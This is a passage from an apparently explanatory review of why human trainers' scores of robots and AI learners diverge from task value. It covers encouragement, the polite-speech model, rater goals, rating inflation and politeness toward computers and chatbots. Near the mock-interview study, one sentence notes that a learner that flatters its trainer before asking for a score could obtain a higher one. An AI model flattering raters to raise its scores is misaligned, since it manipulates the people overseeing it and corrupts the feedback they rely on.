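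The alright dog fits this account less well. It took the detour in all three rounds, so the step was no better or worse than its usual behaviour and had an advantage of zero. Trainers should have given neutral feedback, but their average was the lowest of the three groups, although the difference from the good dog's group was not reliable. Perhaps they expected some improvement after two rounds of training and criticised its absence. A trainer who judges the learner against expected progress will turn critical sooner than the formula predicts.

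MacGlashan and colleagues regard policy-dependent feedback as useful teaching because it lets a trainer reward partial progress before the learner can do the whole task, and spend less effort on what the learner already does well. They designed an algorithm, COACH, to learn from such feedback. An algorithm that assumes every action has one fixed score would misinterpret it. If it received the median scores for the bad dog and then for the good dog, +24 and −18, it would average them to +3 and treat the detour as neither good nor bad.

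### Partial credit for failed attempts

Trainers can also encourage a learner by giving credit for a near miss. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues studied this kind of credit in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, with 36 people and a robot that played the card game Set. Each card has a number, a shape, a colour and a fill. Three cards make a set if each of these features is either the same on all three cards or different on all three. The robot had to find the only set among twelve cards, and people scored every attempt from 1 to 10.

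The researchers had scripted the robot's choices, but told people their scores would help it learn later. After each attempt, a bell or buzzer signaled the result, and the robot showed happy or sad eyes.

People gave correct answers 9.87 on average and wrong ones 4.20. Everyone gave some wrong answers more credit than others, but they disagreed about which deserved it. A wrong answer can be close because it contains one or two of the right cards, or because its cards obey the rule on some of the features. Nine people considered only the number of right cards, seven considered only the features, and 20 considered both.

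Suppose one trainer starts at 1 point and adds 3 for each right card, while another starts at 1 and adds 2.25 for each feature that obeys the rule. Both give the correct answer a 10. If the robot picks two of the right cards but breaks the rule on all four features, the first trainer gives it a 7 and the second a 1. If it picks three wrong cards that obey the rule on three features, the first gives it a 1 and the second a 7.75.

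Georgiou and colleagues tested whether such differences matter by fitting a formula of this kind to each person's scores and using each formula as an artificial trainer for a neural network, on millions of smaller boards with eight cards. Each network then had to solve 1,000 new boards by picking the three cards for which it predicted the highest score. The networks solved 62.9% of the boards on average, but the best solved all of them and the worst only 3.2%. Guessing would solve 1.8%, since there are 56 ways to choose three cards from eight.

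The formulas made no random errors, so the gap came from how they assigned credit, possibly because the features can be checked from the three chosen cards alone, while counting the right cards requires knowing where the set is, which is what the network has to learn. Networks did not learn significantly better from people who knew more about machine learning or had played Set before.

The scores show little sign of sympathy. The number of right cards and the features accounted for 84% of the variation in a typical person's scores, which suggests that people mostly reported how close the robot had come. Before each of the robot's turns, people tried the same board themselves, and they failed to solve 173 of 288 within the minute allowed. Their scores had almost no correlation with how hard they had found the board (r = 0.01), whereas a sympathetic trainer might be more generous on boards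 she had also failed to solve. This analysis would not detect a fixed bonus, because if someone added two points to every failure out of kindness, the fitted formula would only have a higher baseline.

### Encouragement, honest reporting or fatigue

The motive matters to a designer because each one calls for a different correction. If trainers honestly report improvement, a learner that remembers its own past behaviour can work out the task value from their scores. If they are encouraging it, it also needs to know how easily they think it gets discouraged. If they are tired, it should treat their silence as missing data. Researchers can tell the three apart by changing one thing at a time:

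| Change | Encouragement | Honest report of improvement | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner did worse before, and the session is no longer | More praise | More praise | No effect |
| A competent learner starts to fail | Feedback picks up | Feedback picks up | Feedback stays low |
| Trainers get a separate button for encouragement | Less praise through the main channel | No effect | No effect |
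| The learner seems easily discouraged but performs the same | More praise | No effect | No effect |

The experiment with the three dogs made the first change. Its result counts against fatigue but does not rule out the other two explanations, because the bad dog did improve and its trainers' feedback could have reflected that.

Tapering alone is weaker evidence that feedback follows the learner's progress. Cederborg and colleagues cite work by Isbell and others in which people stopped rewarding an agent once it seemed to have learned its task, and in the dog experiments described earlier, treats for correct moves shrank as the dog improved. In both cases, the trainers had also been training for longer by then, which could explain the decline. Trainers may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to progress. Cederborg's Pac-Man judges gave no feedback about 30% of the time, although they were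 watching short recordings of games that did not change in response to them.

Ratings can drift upward over a session even when the robot has not improved. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) had 90 people judge 200 short clips of a robot trying to press a button, without telling them that the second hundred clips were identical to the first. Average ratings rose for 48 people, fell for 26 and hardly moved for 16. As a possible explanation, the researchers suggest that people expected the robot to do well at such a simple task.

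Thomaz and Breazeal made the third change, adding a separate button, in a later version of Sophie's Kitchen. Cederborg and colleagues describe the button as a channel for motivation and say that trainers who had it were less inclined to use the evaluation channel for encouragement. MacQuarrie describes it as a way to reward the robot directly and reports that it evened out the amounts of positive and negative feedback. This is the best evidence from the Sophie experiments that encouragement caused part of the excess praise, since an extra button would not be expected to reduce praise that came from fatigue or honest reporting. The button might also have suggested to trainers that the main channel was for criticism as well as praise.

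The rival explanation is that people stop criticising a learner that ignores them. This led to another version of Sophie, which undid its last action after negative feedback. According to MacQuarrie, trainers then felt less ignored and Sophie learned faster. Both explanations could be partly right.

The clearest evidence for the fourth change comes from praise between people. In *That's Not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, Brummelman and colleagues (2014) asked adults how they would praise imaginary children with high or low self-esteem. The adults were more likely to inflate their praise ("incredibly beautiful" instead of "beautiful") for the children with low self-esteem. They had not grown tired of teaching these children or seen them improve, so neither could explain the difference. The researchers found the same pattern when they filmed parents giving their own children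 maths exercises at home, although there the children's self-esteem could have been correlated with other differences between families.

In a third study, children made a drawing and received inflated praise, ordinary praise or none, then chose what to draw next. Inflated praise made children with low self-esteem less willing to take on difficult drawings and children with high self-esteem more willing. The adults had inflated their praise most for children with low self-esteem.

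A more direct test would ask trainers for two scores, one sent to the learner and one kept private. An honest trainer's two scores would match. An encouraging trainer would send a struggling learner a score higher than the private one, and the gap should close as the learner gains confidence. A tired trainer might send nothing but could still give a private score when asked. None of these studies of robots and virtual learners collected both scores.

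## Kindness and self-presentation in judging another's work

Quartz's *New evidence suggests women get kinder, less honest feedback at work* describes an experiment in which 66 people graded an essay without knowing who had written it, then gave feedback to the writer. When the writer was called Sarah, the graders tended to raise their original grade by about 9%. The essay was the same, so the increase reflects the graders' aims more than the quality of the writing.

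Raising Sarah's grade to spare her feelings is a white lie, but the graders may also have been thinking of themselves. Washington State University's *Fear of appearing prejudiced can inhibit accurate performance feedback to women* (2024) describes research on the connection between overly positive reviews of women at work and protective paternalism, the belief that women need careful handling and protection from harm. Another motive, mentioned in the title, is the reviewer's fear of looking prejudiced. Reviewers may give a woman the same inflated grade whether they want to protect her or themselves.

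*Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler, et al., 2020) presents a mathematical model that separates the motives of kindness and self-presentation. The model applies to spoken feedback, where the choice of words can reveal more than a grade does.

### How a trainer chooses her words

In the model's standard example, Bob (the learner) has recited a poem and asks Ann (the trainer), who knows a lot about poems, how good it was. Ann privately rates it 0, 1, 2 or 3 hearts. She chooses her words by imagining how Bob will interpret them, and Bob interprets them by imagining why she chose them. They could keep reasoning about each other's reasoning forever, so the model starts with an imaginary learner who takes every word literally and adds just three more steps of reasoning.

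The literal learner's belief after hearing the words *w* is

L₀(s | w) ∝ M(w, s) · P(s).

Here *s* is the number of hearts Ann thinks the poem deserves, which is her task value, not the state *s* of earlier sections. M(w, s) is how well the words fit a poem of that quality, which the researchers measured by asking 51 other people. P(s) is how likely the learner thought each value of *s* was beforehand. Bob has no idea how good his poem was, so all four values start out equally likely.

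Suppose the literal learner assigns probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 and 0 to 0, 1, 2 and 3 hearts after hearing "bad", and 0, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 after hearing "good". All the numbers in this example are invented.

The next step is a simple trainer, who wants to inform this literal learner and also to please him. The value to her of saying *w* is

U(w; s; φ) = φ · ln L₀(s | w) + (1 − φ) · E[V(s)] − C(w).

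The first term is informational utility, the logarithm of the probability that the learner assigns to the truth. It is 0 if he is certain of the truth and falls as that probability drops. The second is prosocial utility. V(s) is how much the learner would like his poem to deserve *s* hearts, which the researchers set equal to *s*, and E[V(s)] is its average over what he now believes. The goal weight φ, between 0 and 1, is how much the trainer cares about informing him rather than pleasing him. C(w) is a small penalty for each extra word.

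Suppose Ann thinks the poem deserves 1 heart:

| | "Bad" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the learner gives to 1 heart | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Informational utility | −0.80 | −2.30 |
| Prosocial utility | 0.65 | 2.35 |

"Bad" is better by 1.50 for informing Bob, and "good" is better by 1.70 for pleasing him. If we ignore the cost of words, the two are equal when 1.50φ = 1.70(1 − φ), which gives φ ≈ 0.53. Below that, she prefers "good", so she would mislead him even if she gave equal weight to informing and pleasing him.

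The trainer doesn't always choose the better option. The model uses a softmax rule,

S₁(w | s, φ) ∝ exp(α · U(w; s; φ)),

which is the Boltzmann formula from the first section with α in place of β and with this mixture of goals in place of task value. At α = 3, a trainer with φ = 0.3 calls the poem "good" about 90% of the time, and one with φ = 0.8 does so about 7% of the time. So the model keeps the usual assumption that trainers choose noisily and drops the assumption that they only want to report task value.

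### What a suspicious learner infers

Real people know that trainers are sometimes being nice. The third step is therefore a suspicious learner, who works out the quality of his poem and the trainer's motive together:

L₁(s, φ | w) ∝ S₁(w | s, φ) · P(s) · P(φ).

P(φ) is what the learner expects of trainers before this one speaks. Yoon and colleagues treat every φ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose instead that half of trainers are candid, with φ = 0.8, and half are kind, with φ = 0.2, and that α = 3 for both. Suppose also that they can say "terrible", and that a literal learner who hears it assigns a probability of 0.80 to 0 hearts and 0.20 to 1 heart.

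| Trainer says | Average hearts, taken literally | Average hearts, to the suspicious learner | Chance that the trainer is candid |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 0.20 | 0.09 | 72% |
| "Bad" | 0.65 | 0.50 | 60% |
| "Good" | 2.35 | 2.20 | 41% |

The suspicious learner assumes each poem is a little worse than the feedback suggests, because a kind trainer might have said the same thing about a worse poem. When the trainer calls a poem "good", this learner thinks there is a 20% chance that it deserves only 1 heart, twice the chance a literal learner would give. A kind trainer would call a 1-heart poem "good" about 95% of the time. Harsh feedback is easier to interpret, since a trainer wouldn't give it out of kindness.

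The last step is the trainer the model is really about, who speaks to the suspicious learner and knows that he is judging her too. Her utilities are

- informational: U_inf(w; s) = ln L₁(s | w)
- prosocial: U_soc(w) = E[V(s)], averaged over L₁(s | w)
- presentational: U_pres(w; φ) = ln L₁(φ | w)

The first two work as before, except that the suspicious learner has replaced the literal one. Presentational utility is the new part. In it, φ is the balance of motives that she wants the learner to see in her, which need not be her real one. L₁(φ | w) is how strongly he believes in that balance after hearing her. The total is

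U_total = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pres · U_pres − C(w),

where the three goal weights ω add up to 1, and she chooses her words by the same softmax rule:

S₂(w | s, ω) ∝ exp(α · U_total).

Only the informational term contains *s*. The pleasure a word gives Bob and the impression it makes on him don't depend on how good the poem really was, because he doesn't know that. So the more a trainer cares about being kind or looking good, the less her words vary with the quality of what she is judging.

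### Why a wish to look honest makes feedback harsher

A trainer's concern for how she appears to others, called presentational utility, can make her feedback gentler or harsher. A trainer who wants to look kind praises the work extravagantly, while one who wants to look honest has to say things that a kind person would avoid saying.

In the example with two kinds of trainer, if Ann puts a weight of 0.6 on informing Bob and 0.4 on pleasing him, she would rather call the 1-heart poem "good" than "bad". If half of the total weight moves to looking candid, leaving 0.3 for informing him and 0.2 for pleasing him, she prefers "bad", which is more accurate. But if she puts more than about 91% of the weight on looking candid and the rest on informing Bob, she calls the poem "terrible", which is harsher than her own opinion. If she cared only about looking candid, she would say "terrible" 56% of the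 time about any poem, including one she loved.

Such extreme weights are unlikely in one person, but Yoon and colleagues suggest that a group could become overly critical if each member speaks a little more negatively than they feel in order to seem informative. The researchers did not test this possibility and left it for later research. The guests in the first section who admire high standards would have this effect on the robot's owner.

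A trainer may also want to look both kind and honest. This is difficult if the poem was awful, because "terrible" looks unkind and "amazing" looks dishonest. In the model, she uses an indirect phrase such as "it wasn't terrible", which literally means only that the poem was better than terrible. If she had only wanted to inform Bob, she would have used a more exact word, and if she had only wanted to please him, she would have used a nicer one. Bob can guess that she was trying to do both, and that the poem was rather poor. A suspicious learner therefore learns more about a 1-heart poem from "wasn't terrible" than the phrase literally conveys.

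### What 202 people thought Ann would say

Yoon and colleagues developed the model over several preliminary experiments, then tested it in a new experiment whose design and analysis they had preregistered. Preregistration matters here because a model with this many adjustable parts could otherwise be altered until it fit the data.

The 202 participants, recruited online in the United States, each read 12 short scenarios like the one about the poem. The scenarios covered every combination of four levels of quality (0 to 3 hearts) and three goals. Ann wanted to give accurate feedback, to make Bob feel good, or to do both. Participants then chose what she would be most likely to say, picking "It was" or "It wasn't" from one menu and "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing" from another. The instructions never mentioned how Ann wanted to come across.

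When Ann wanted to be both accurate and kind and the poem deserved 0 hearts, people strongly preferred the negated phrases "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad". Their use of "wasn't" rose more steeply as quality fell than it did when she had either goal alone. The difference from the kindness-only condition is less certain, because its 95% interval (−0.92 to −0.07) came close to zero.

The researchers then fitted seven versions of the model, one for each combination of the three utilities. They compared the versions using Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one model than under another and penalise models flexible enough to fit almost any data. In the table, a more negative number means the version did worse against the full model.

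| Utilities in the model | Variance explained | Log Bayes factor against the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, prosocial, presentational | 97% | – |
| Informational, presentational | 96% | −11.14 |
| Informational, prosocial | 92% | −25.06 |
| Informational | 83% | −274.89 |
| Prosocial, presentational | 23% | −864 |
| Presentational | 23% | −873.83 |
| Prosocial | 22% | −885.52 |

The three versions without informational utility fail badly because, without *s* in the formula, they must predict the same mixture of words for a 0-heart poem as for a 3-heart one. Among the rest, the full model and the version without prosocial utility explain nearly the same share of the variance. Yoon and colleagues warn that these percentages are inflated, because people almost never chose certain phrases and any sensible model predicts that. The Bayes factor is more decisive. The data are at least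 50,000 times more probable under the full model than under the runner-up. Only the full model reproduced the strong preference for "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad" about a 0-heart poem when Ann had both goals.

This is good evidence that people expect trainers to manage both how they come across and how the other person feels. It is weaker evidence about what trainers do, because participants were predicting what an imaginary character, Ann, would say, with no real poem or friendship at stake.

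### How much each goal counted

The researchers did not tell the model how much each goal should count. They estimated the weights from people's choices, separately for each of Ann's goals:

| Ann's goal | Informational weight | Prosocial weight | Presentational weight | Projected φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Be kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

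The instructions worked as intended, with the prosocial weight highest when Ann wanted to be kind and almost zero when she wanted to be accurate. Surprisingly, presentational utility has the largest weight in every row. Its weight is highest when Ann was supposed to give accurate feedback, which is what a designer would ask of people rating a learner's behaviour.

The last column gives the motives Ann seemed to want Bob to see, from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative). Even when she aimed for accuracy, she apparently wanted to look balanced (0.49), so there is no sign here that people try to look as honest as possible. The harshness described above would need a setting that rewards looking tough.

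The size of each weight depends on the units of its utility, so the weights can't be read as percentages of a speaker's concern. Prosocial utility is measured in hearts, while the other two are logarithms of probabilities. If the researchers had scored the poems out of 30 instead of 3, the prosocial weight would have to be smaller to produce the same choices. The estimates also depend on which utilities the model includes. Without self-presentation, the prosocial weight was 0.18 for accuracy, 0.61 for kindness and 0.46 for both, much higher than in the full model. Some of the behavior counted as kindness in the simpler model is counted as self-presentation in the full one. Fitting such a model to real feedback is likely to produce the same ambiguity.

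Yoon and colleagues also do not try to model how a social situation leads to a particular set of weights, a process they call complex. They expect both the weights and the value people place on hearing good news to differ between cultures. So a designer can't take the weights from this experiment (0.36, 0.11 and 0.54) and apply them to a robot's owner.

### Raters with a goal in mind

Research on performance appraisal, the rating of people's work by colleagues or managers, tests the same idea with real judgements. In *Effects of rater goals on rating patterns* (Wong and Kwong, 2007), 104 undergraduates rated the other members of their project groups in a course where the projects counted towards grades. The researchers gave the raters different goals, and the goal of keeping group harmony raised the average rating and lowered discriminability, the extent to which ratings distinguish good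 performers from poor ones.

In *The Roles of Rater Goals and Ratee Performance Levels*, Wang, Wong and Kwong (2010) studied whose ratings change with the rater's goal. In their first study, 103 people rated their peers with one of four goals: to keep harmony, to be fair, to motivate, or, as the control, to identify each person's strengths and weaknesses. According to HKUST (2010), a Hong Kong university that took part in the research, students pursuing harmony raised the scores of low and medium performers significantly and those of high performers only minimally.

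The polite-speech model would predict this. An honest rating already pleases a strong performer, so kindness and accuracy conflict only for weaker ones. The researchers had expected raters with the other two goals, fairness and motivation, to mark high performers down, either to even things out or to keep them striving. Instead, these raters also raised high performers' scores, though by much less than low performers'.

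Raters who are more generous to weaker performers narrow the gaps between scores, as the kind owner did in the first section. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three group members deserve 3, 5 and 8 out of 10, and a rater who wants harmony adds 2, 1 and 0. The ratings become 5, 6 and 8. The order stays the same, but the gap between the weakest two shrinks from 2 points to 1. If each rating also contains a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that the weakest member is rated above the middle one rises from about 8% to 24%. The learner needs more ratings to detect the difference, and still underestimates its size.

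In the second study, 120 people watched a clip of *The Apprentice*, a television contest in business skills, and rated six members of a team. The harmony goal now had no significant effect, as one would expect when raters will never meet the people they rate, but the other goals still did. Raters who wanted to motivate raised the scores of low performers, and raters who wanted to be fair lowered the scores of high performers. Discriminability fell in both cases. Distance from the recipient therefore seems to remove some social goals but not others, at least when an experimenter supplies them.

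That qualification applies to all three experiments, because the researchers gave the raters their goals. Assigning goals helps to show cause and effect, but it doesn't show how often raters hold such goals unprompted. Murphy, Cleveland and colleagues (2004), in *Raters who pursue different goals give different ratings*, measured 19 goals that students already had at the start of a semester and compared them with the students' evaluations of their teachers at the end. The goals accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings after adjustment for differences between teachers. Goals measured again later in the semester accounted for another 7%, but by then students had seen much of the teaching, and a poor teacher may have changed their goals as well as their ratings. These results suggest that goals have a real but modest effect, and that most of the variation in ordinary ratings comes from other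 sources.

The model of polite speech has no separate terms for motivation and fairness, and it omits other aims that real raters have. *Leniency Bias in Performance Ratings* lists eight explanations for generous ratings that psychologists proposed more than half a century ago. Some fit presentational utility only if the audience is someone other than the recipient. A manager may fear that a poor rating for a subordinate will reflect badly on her, or may want to win promotions for her staff so that they see her as having influence higher up. In the model, Ann cares only about what Bob thinks of her, so a fuller version would need a separate presentational term for each audience.

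### When everyone can see the rating

Scores in online marketplaces can inflate when many raters share the same reluctance for years. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017), in *Reputation in the Long-Run*, studied a marketplace where feedback scores had risen so far that many had reached the top of the scale. Raters had become more satisfied, but at least 35–45% of the rise came from lower standards. Raters were candid in a new type of feedback while it was private, but those scores also began to inflate when they suddenly became public.

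*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) attributes the pressure to inflate ratings to raters' wish not to harm the seller. This differs from sparing feelings, because a bad public rating can lose a seller future work even if the seller isn't upset by it. It also makes inflation reinforce itself. Once most people give five stars, future customers read four as a warning, so a rater who means "quite good" now has to give five to avoid doing harm. The same rating then stands for a lower task value than it did a few years earlier. In the paper's model, ratings are useful because they can harm sellers, which is also why raters inflate them.

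The contrast between private and public feedback is stronger evidence than the scenarios about Ann, because the raters were judging real transactions. But either kindness or self-protection could explain it, because public criticism can harm the seller and make the seller angry at the rater.

### Criticism that nobody gives

Ann had to choose one of eight phrases and couldn't stay silent. Outside the laboratory, silence may be the most common polite response to a problem. In *“Just Letting You Know…” Underestimating Others' Desire for Constructive Feedback*, Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues (2022) sent researchers onto a university campus with a red marker line, a smear of chocolate or smudged lipstick on their faces. Each researcher talked to passers-by long enough that they had to look at her, then gave them a survey. Of the 155 people who admitted noticing the mark, four (2.6%) told her.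 Another 57 said they hadn't noticed it, which the researchers found hard to believe.

Afterwards, people explained in the survey why they had kept quiet. About 40% of their comments concerned the other person, such as not wanting to embarrass her, and 37% concerned themselves, such as not wanting to seem rude. These groups correspond roughly to prosocial and presentational utility. Only 3% of comments mentioned that speaking up might help her. People don't always give their real reasons. Some said they couldn't be bothered, and others may have felt the same but given a reason that sounded better. These were also strangers who had come to fill in a survey, and nobody had asked them for feedback.

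A later experiment removed both objections. Fifty pairs of friends, roommates or romantic partners met online, and the researchers asked one member of each pair to think of real criticism that would help the other. Before hearing it, the recipients rated how much they wanted the feedback at 6.98 out of 10 on average, while the givers guessed 5.18. Given a choice, 86% of recipients and 48% of givers would have gone ahead with the feedback.

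In the last experiment, one student in each of 102 pairs gave a practice speech, received feedback from the other and then gave a final speech. The best speaker would win $50 and their partner $25, so the feedback-givers had a reason to be useful. They still underestimated how much the speakers wanted feedback (5.24 versus 7.25 on a ten-point scale). Speakers who received more constructive comments improved more, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.23), and better practice speeches had received fewer such comments. The result is consistent with harm from withholding feedback, but does not establish it.

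(Francesca Gino, one of the paper's four authors, has been at the centre of a dispute over data in other research. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #5*, a page about the origin of this paper's data, the other three state that she neither collected nor analysed any of it and that their audit found nothing that would change the results.)

In the terms of the polite-speech model, these people seem to have the wrong V. They consider how the criticism will make the recipient feel and neglect what it will be worth to her later. Another of the paper's experiments supports this reading. People recalled a chance to give feedback and guessed how much the recipient wanted it. Their guesses averaged 4.21 out of 10, compared with 5.75 if they first imagined receiving the feedback themselves and 5.06 if they imagined someone else delivering it. Recipients reported 7.80. Thinking about the recipient's position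 therefore helped more than removing the giver's own discomfort, but both guesses were still well below what recipients reported.

Yoon and colleagues anticipate part of this, suggesting that a forward-looking prosocial utility could explain why being informative is often nice. The utility in their own model counts only how pleasant the news is to hear. It also assumes that the trainer knows what would please the learner. Achimova, Franke and Butz (2025), in *The alignment model of indirect communication*, note that most models of polite language share this assumption, and they built one for speakers who are unsure of the other person's opinion. Someone who doesn't know what her companion thinks of an election result may call it "interesting" and wait for the reply before giving her own view. Three experiments supported the model's general predictions. A trainer who is unsure whether criticism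 is welcome faces a similar problem, but a learner who only receives scores cannot tell the trainer that criticism is welcome.

All these recipients were people, and prosocial utility depends on the trainer believing that she can hurt the recipient's feelings. Whether trainers believe this about robots is a separate empirical question. Presentational utility might not depend on the robot having feelings, as long as someone the trainer cares about can see the score.

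## Politeness and competition when the learner is a machine

People soften their criticism of a friend's poem to avoid hurting the friend. A table-laying robot has no feelings to hurt, as far as its owner knows, so she could score what she sees. To test whether people are polite to machines anyway, researchers have changed who asks for the score. Most diners would tell a chef that they liked a mediocre meal, but they would be franker with someone who hadn't cooked it. If people also rate a machine higher when the machine itself asks than when something else asks, they are being polite to it.

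In most of these experiments, the machine did not learn from its ratings, so participants had no reason to teach or encourage it. This makes a difference in ratings easier to attribute to politeness.

### A computer that asked how well it had taught

Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) ran two such experiments with 30 people each. In one the computer spoke, and in the other it only displayed text. It presented 20 facts about American life, gave a 12-question test and then went through the answers. As it did so, it also praised its own teaching, which made the polite opinion clear. Everyone received the same facts and the same score, eight out of twelve.

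Participants then rated the computer on 21 scales, such as "helpful", "fair" and "warm". Ten people did this on the computer that had taught them, ten on a second computer and ten on paper. The first group gave the highest ratings. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports that the combined score in the original experiment was 5.6 when participants answered on the same computer and 4.5 when they answered on a different one. Across the two experiments, the first group's ratings were 1.07 to 2.06 standard deviations higher than the other groups', which is a very large difference for this kind of research.

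The first group's answers also varied less (an average spread of 2.0 against 2.5). The researchers took this as a sign of white lies, because polite answers vary less than honest ones.

Participants insisted that they had not been polite to a computer. Nass and his colleagues concluded that the reaction is automatic. For nearly all of human history, only people used language or gave praise, so the brain responds to these cues as if a person were behind them. This explanation became known as the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory. It implies that experience with computers should make no difference.

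The politeness effect was probably smaller than it looked. With ten people per group, a difference is statistically significant only if it reaches about 0.94 standard deviations. Typical effects in social psychology are closer to 0.4, so if politeness to computers is typical, any significant result from groups this small would make the effect look more than twice as large as it is.

### The same experiment thirty years later

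Heyselaar repeated the text version in 2022 with 132 people in the Netherlands, following the original scripts. The combined score was 5.7 whether the same computer or another one asked the questions, a difference of −0.03 standard deviations. The spread of answers no longer differed either (2.2 and 2.1). The margin of error is about a third of a standard deviation either way, so the result rules out an effect as large as the original, but not a small one.

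Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. The students of the early 1990s used computers every day, but mostly for email and word processing, so a computer that commented on their answers was new to them. On this view, people are polite to a machine only while its social behaviour is unfamiliar.

Heyselaar also raises another explanation, that people now assume all computers are connected. If participants thought the first computer could see what they typed into the second, they may have been polite to both. Both groups in 2022 scored close to the polite group in the original experiment (5.6) rather than the frank one (4.5), which fits this explanation. This is only weak evidence, since the two experiments tested different people in different countries. The paper questionnaire might have settled the question, but Heyselaar left it out because changing from screen to paper could alter ratings by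 itself.

### Phones, animated characters and robots

Other researchers kept the basic design and changed the machine. Hoffmann and colleagues used MAX, a life-sized animated man. Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula varied the computer and the website that asked for the rating, and Carolus and colleagues (2018) used smartphones. In a study at the Bundeswehr University Munich, 107 students talked to Pepper, a humanoid robot.

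| Machine that people rated | Participants | Did people rate it higher when it asked? |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer, 1990s | 30 in each of two experiments | Yes, by 1.07 to 2.06 standard deviations |
| Desktop computer, 2022 | 132 | No (−0.03) |
| Animated character | 63 | On one scale of four (0.66) |
| Computer and website | 72 | No for the computer, yes for the website (0.49) |
| Smartphone | 108 | Not compared with another phone, but yes compared with the participant's own (0.57) |
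| Humanoid robot | 107 | No significant difference |

The later effects are all smaller than the early ones, and those that appear are uncertain. The website effect, for example, has a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.96. If it is real, people may see the software as the one asking, whichever computer it runs on. That would be another reason why moving to an identical computer with an identical display made no difference in 2022.

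The smartphone result is useful for designers. People rated a phone they had just tried more harshly when they answered on their own phone, perhaps because they feel closer to their own and are more honest with it. The owner of the table-laying robot scores it in an app, which may already encourage honest scores if the app is on her own phone and doesn't speak in the robot's voice.

If people are more polite to machines that seem human, a robot that gestures and talks should bring out more politeness than a desktop computer. In Munich, Pepper chatted with each student for about a minute and a half about topics such as pets and favourite colours. Pepper, a smaller robot or a tablet then read out questions about Pepper, which the students answered aloud. They rated Pepper's likability at 3.05 out of 5 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. Politeness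 could explain the gap between the two robots, although it was not statistically significant. It cannot explain why students rated Pepper highest when the tablet, the least human of the three, asked the questions.

The experiment was not a strong test. The students rated the quality of the conversation above 4 out of 5, so they had little criticism to soften. The researchers had planned for a fairly large effect, and later calculated that they would have needed 222 people to detect one of typical size. Everyone had to answer aloud and knew that the researchers were testing a new conversation program. The students averaged 3.30 on a five-point scale when asked whether they had thought of "the human behind the machine". Some may have been polite to the people who built the program, which would have raised the ratings in all three groups.

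### When people think a person is there

None of these experiments compares politeness to a machine with politeness to a person. Researchers can make that comparison by keeping the conversation the same and changing only whether participants believe they are talking to a machine or a person.

In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) asked 130 students to discuss by text which items they would need to survive in a desert. A program sent them all scripted replies, but about half believed they were talking to another student. Those students wrote more per comment (34.9 words against 27.9) and made more remarks about the relationship (11.9 against 2.8 on average). These remarks included compliments, agreement and personal confessions, but also hostility, so they were more socially engaged but not always nicer.

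The experiment mainly measured conversation rather than ratings. The students did rate their partner's expertise, but their ratings did not depend on whether they thought the partner was a person or a program.

Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, found a similar contrast in a mock job interview with 40 students. A recorded voice, distorted so that it could pass for a person or a computer, asked ten questions. Students who believed the interviewer was human smiled during 13% of the questions and filled silences during 47%, compared with 8% and 28% for those who believed it was a computer. The two groups' ratings of the interviewer did not clearly differ.

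That may be because the experiment was too small to find one. The experimenter also handed out the rating forms, so students gave their opinion of the interviewer to someone else, which should make politeness weak even towards a person. Students who got the job did rate the interviewer as more likeable and more expert than those who didn't, whether they believed it was a person or a computer. A learner that flatters its trainer before asking for a score could therefore get a higher one for a reason other than politeness.

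People also seem to show machines less consideration in situations that don't involve talking. *One size fits all?* adapted a test of social mindfulness, or everyday consideration for others, to robots. Participants acted less prosocially towards the robots than people do towards other people, even after the researchers changed the setting and materials to suit robots. In terms of the polite-speech model, people seem to give prosocial utility less weight when the recipient is a machine, though these experiments don't show that the weight drops to zero.

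### Are people polite to chatbots?

If politeness to machines depends on novelty, people may now show it to newer systems rather than to desktop computers. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the CASA effect should apply to chatbots because they are still new and have more advanced social cues than desktop computers. This is a prediction, and the Munich result shows that stronger social cues don't guarantee an effect.

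Age may also matter. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* found no effect in adults aged 18 to 29 but found one in older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51. The authors attribute this to younger people's familiarity with social cues from computers. Heyselaar's participants averaged 22.7 years, so they came from the group least likely to show politeness. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared four generations among 1,530 American adults who used a simulated language model. Members of Gen Z, aged 18 to 26, were less inclined than older generations to treat it as human-like. If these differences carry over to scores, two raters could score the same answer differently because of their ages, and a developer who recruits mostly students would underestimate how polite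 other users are.

Recent studies of politeness to chatbots mostly measure wording. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,684 people became less polite to an AI system over a session. In another study, 25 people used more polite wording with ChatGPT when they spoke than when they typed. Nobody has shown in this setting that more polite wording goes with higher scores. If it does, trainers would score a learner more generously early in a session than later, and the learner would seem to be getting worse when it was not. Yu and colleagues found drift in the opposite direction when people judged identical clips of a robot twice, so a designer can't assume either pattern.

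*Is It Good to Say "Thank You" to ChatGPT?* comes closer to measuring ratings. It compares a chat program that suggested a grateful reply after the chatbot's answer with versions that suggested a neutral acknowledgement or nothing. When people used the grateful replies, they reported that the chatbot had followed their instructions and made an effort. They were judging an answer they had already received, so the thanks cannot have improved it. A developer who puts a "thank you" button before the rating screen might get better ratings for the same answers.

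None of these studies varied who asked for the rating, and a search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that did so for a chatbot, voice agent or robot. We therefore do not know how much people soften their ratings of today's chatbots.

### Who should ask for the rating

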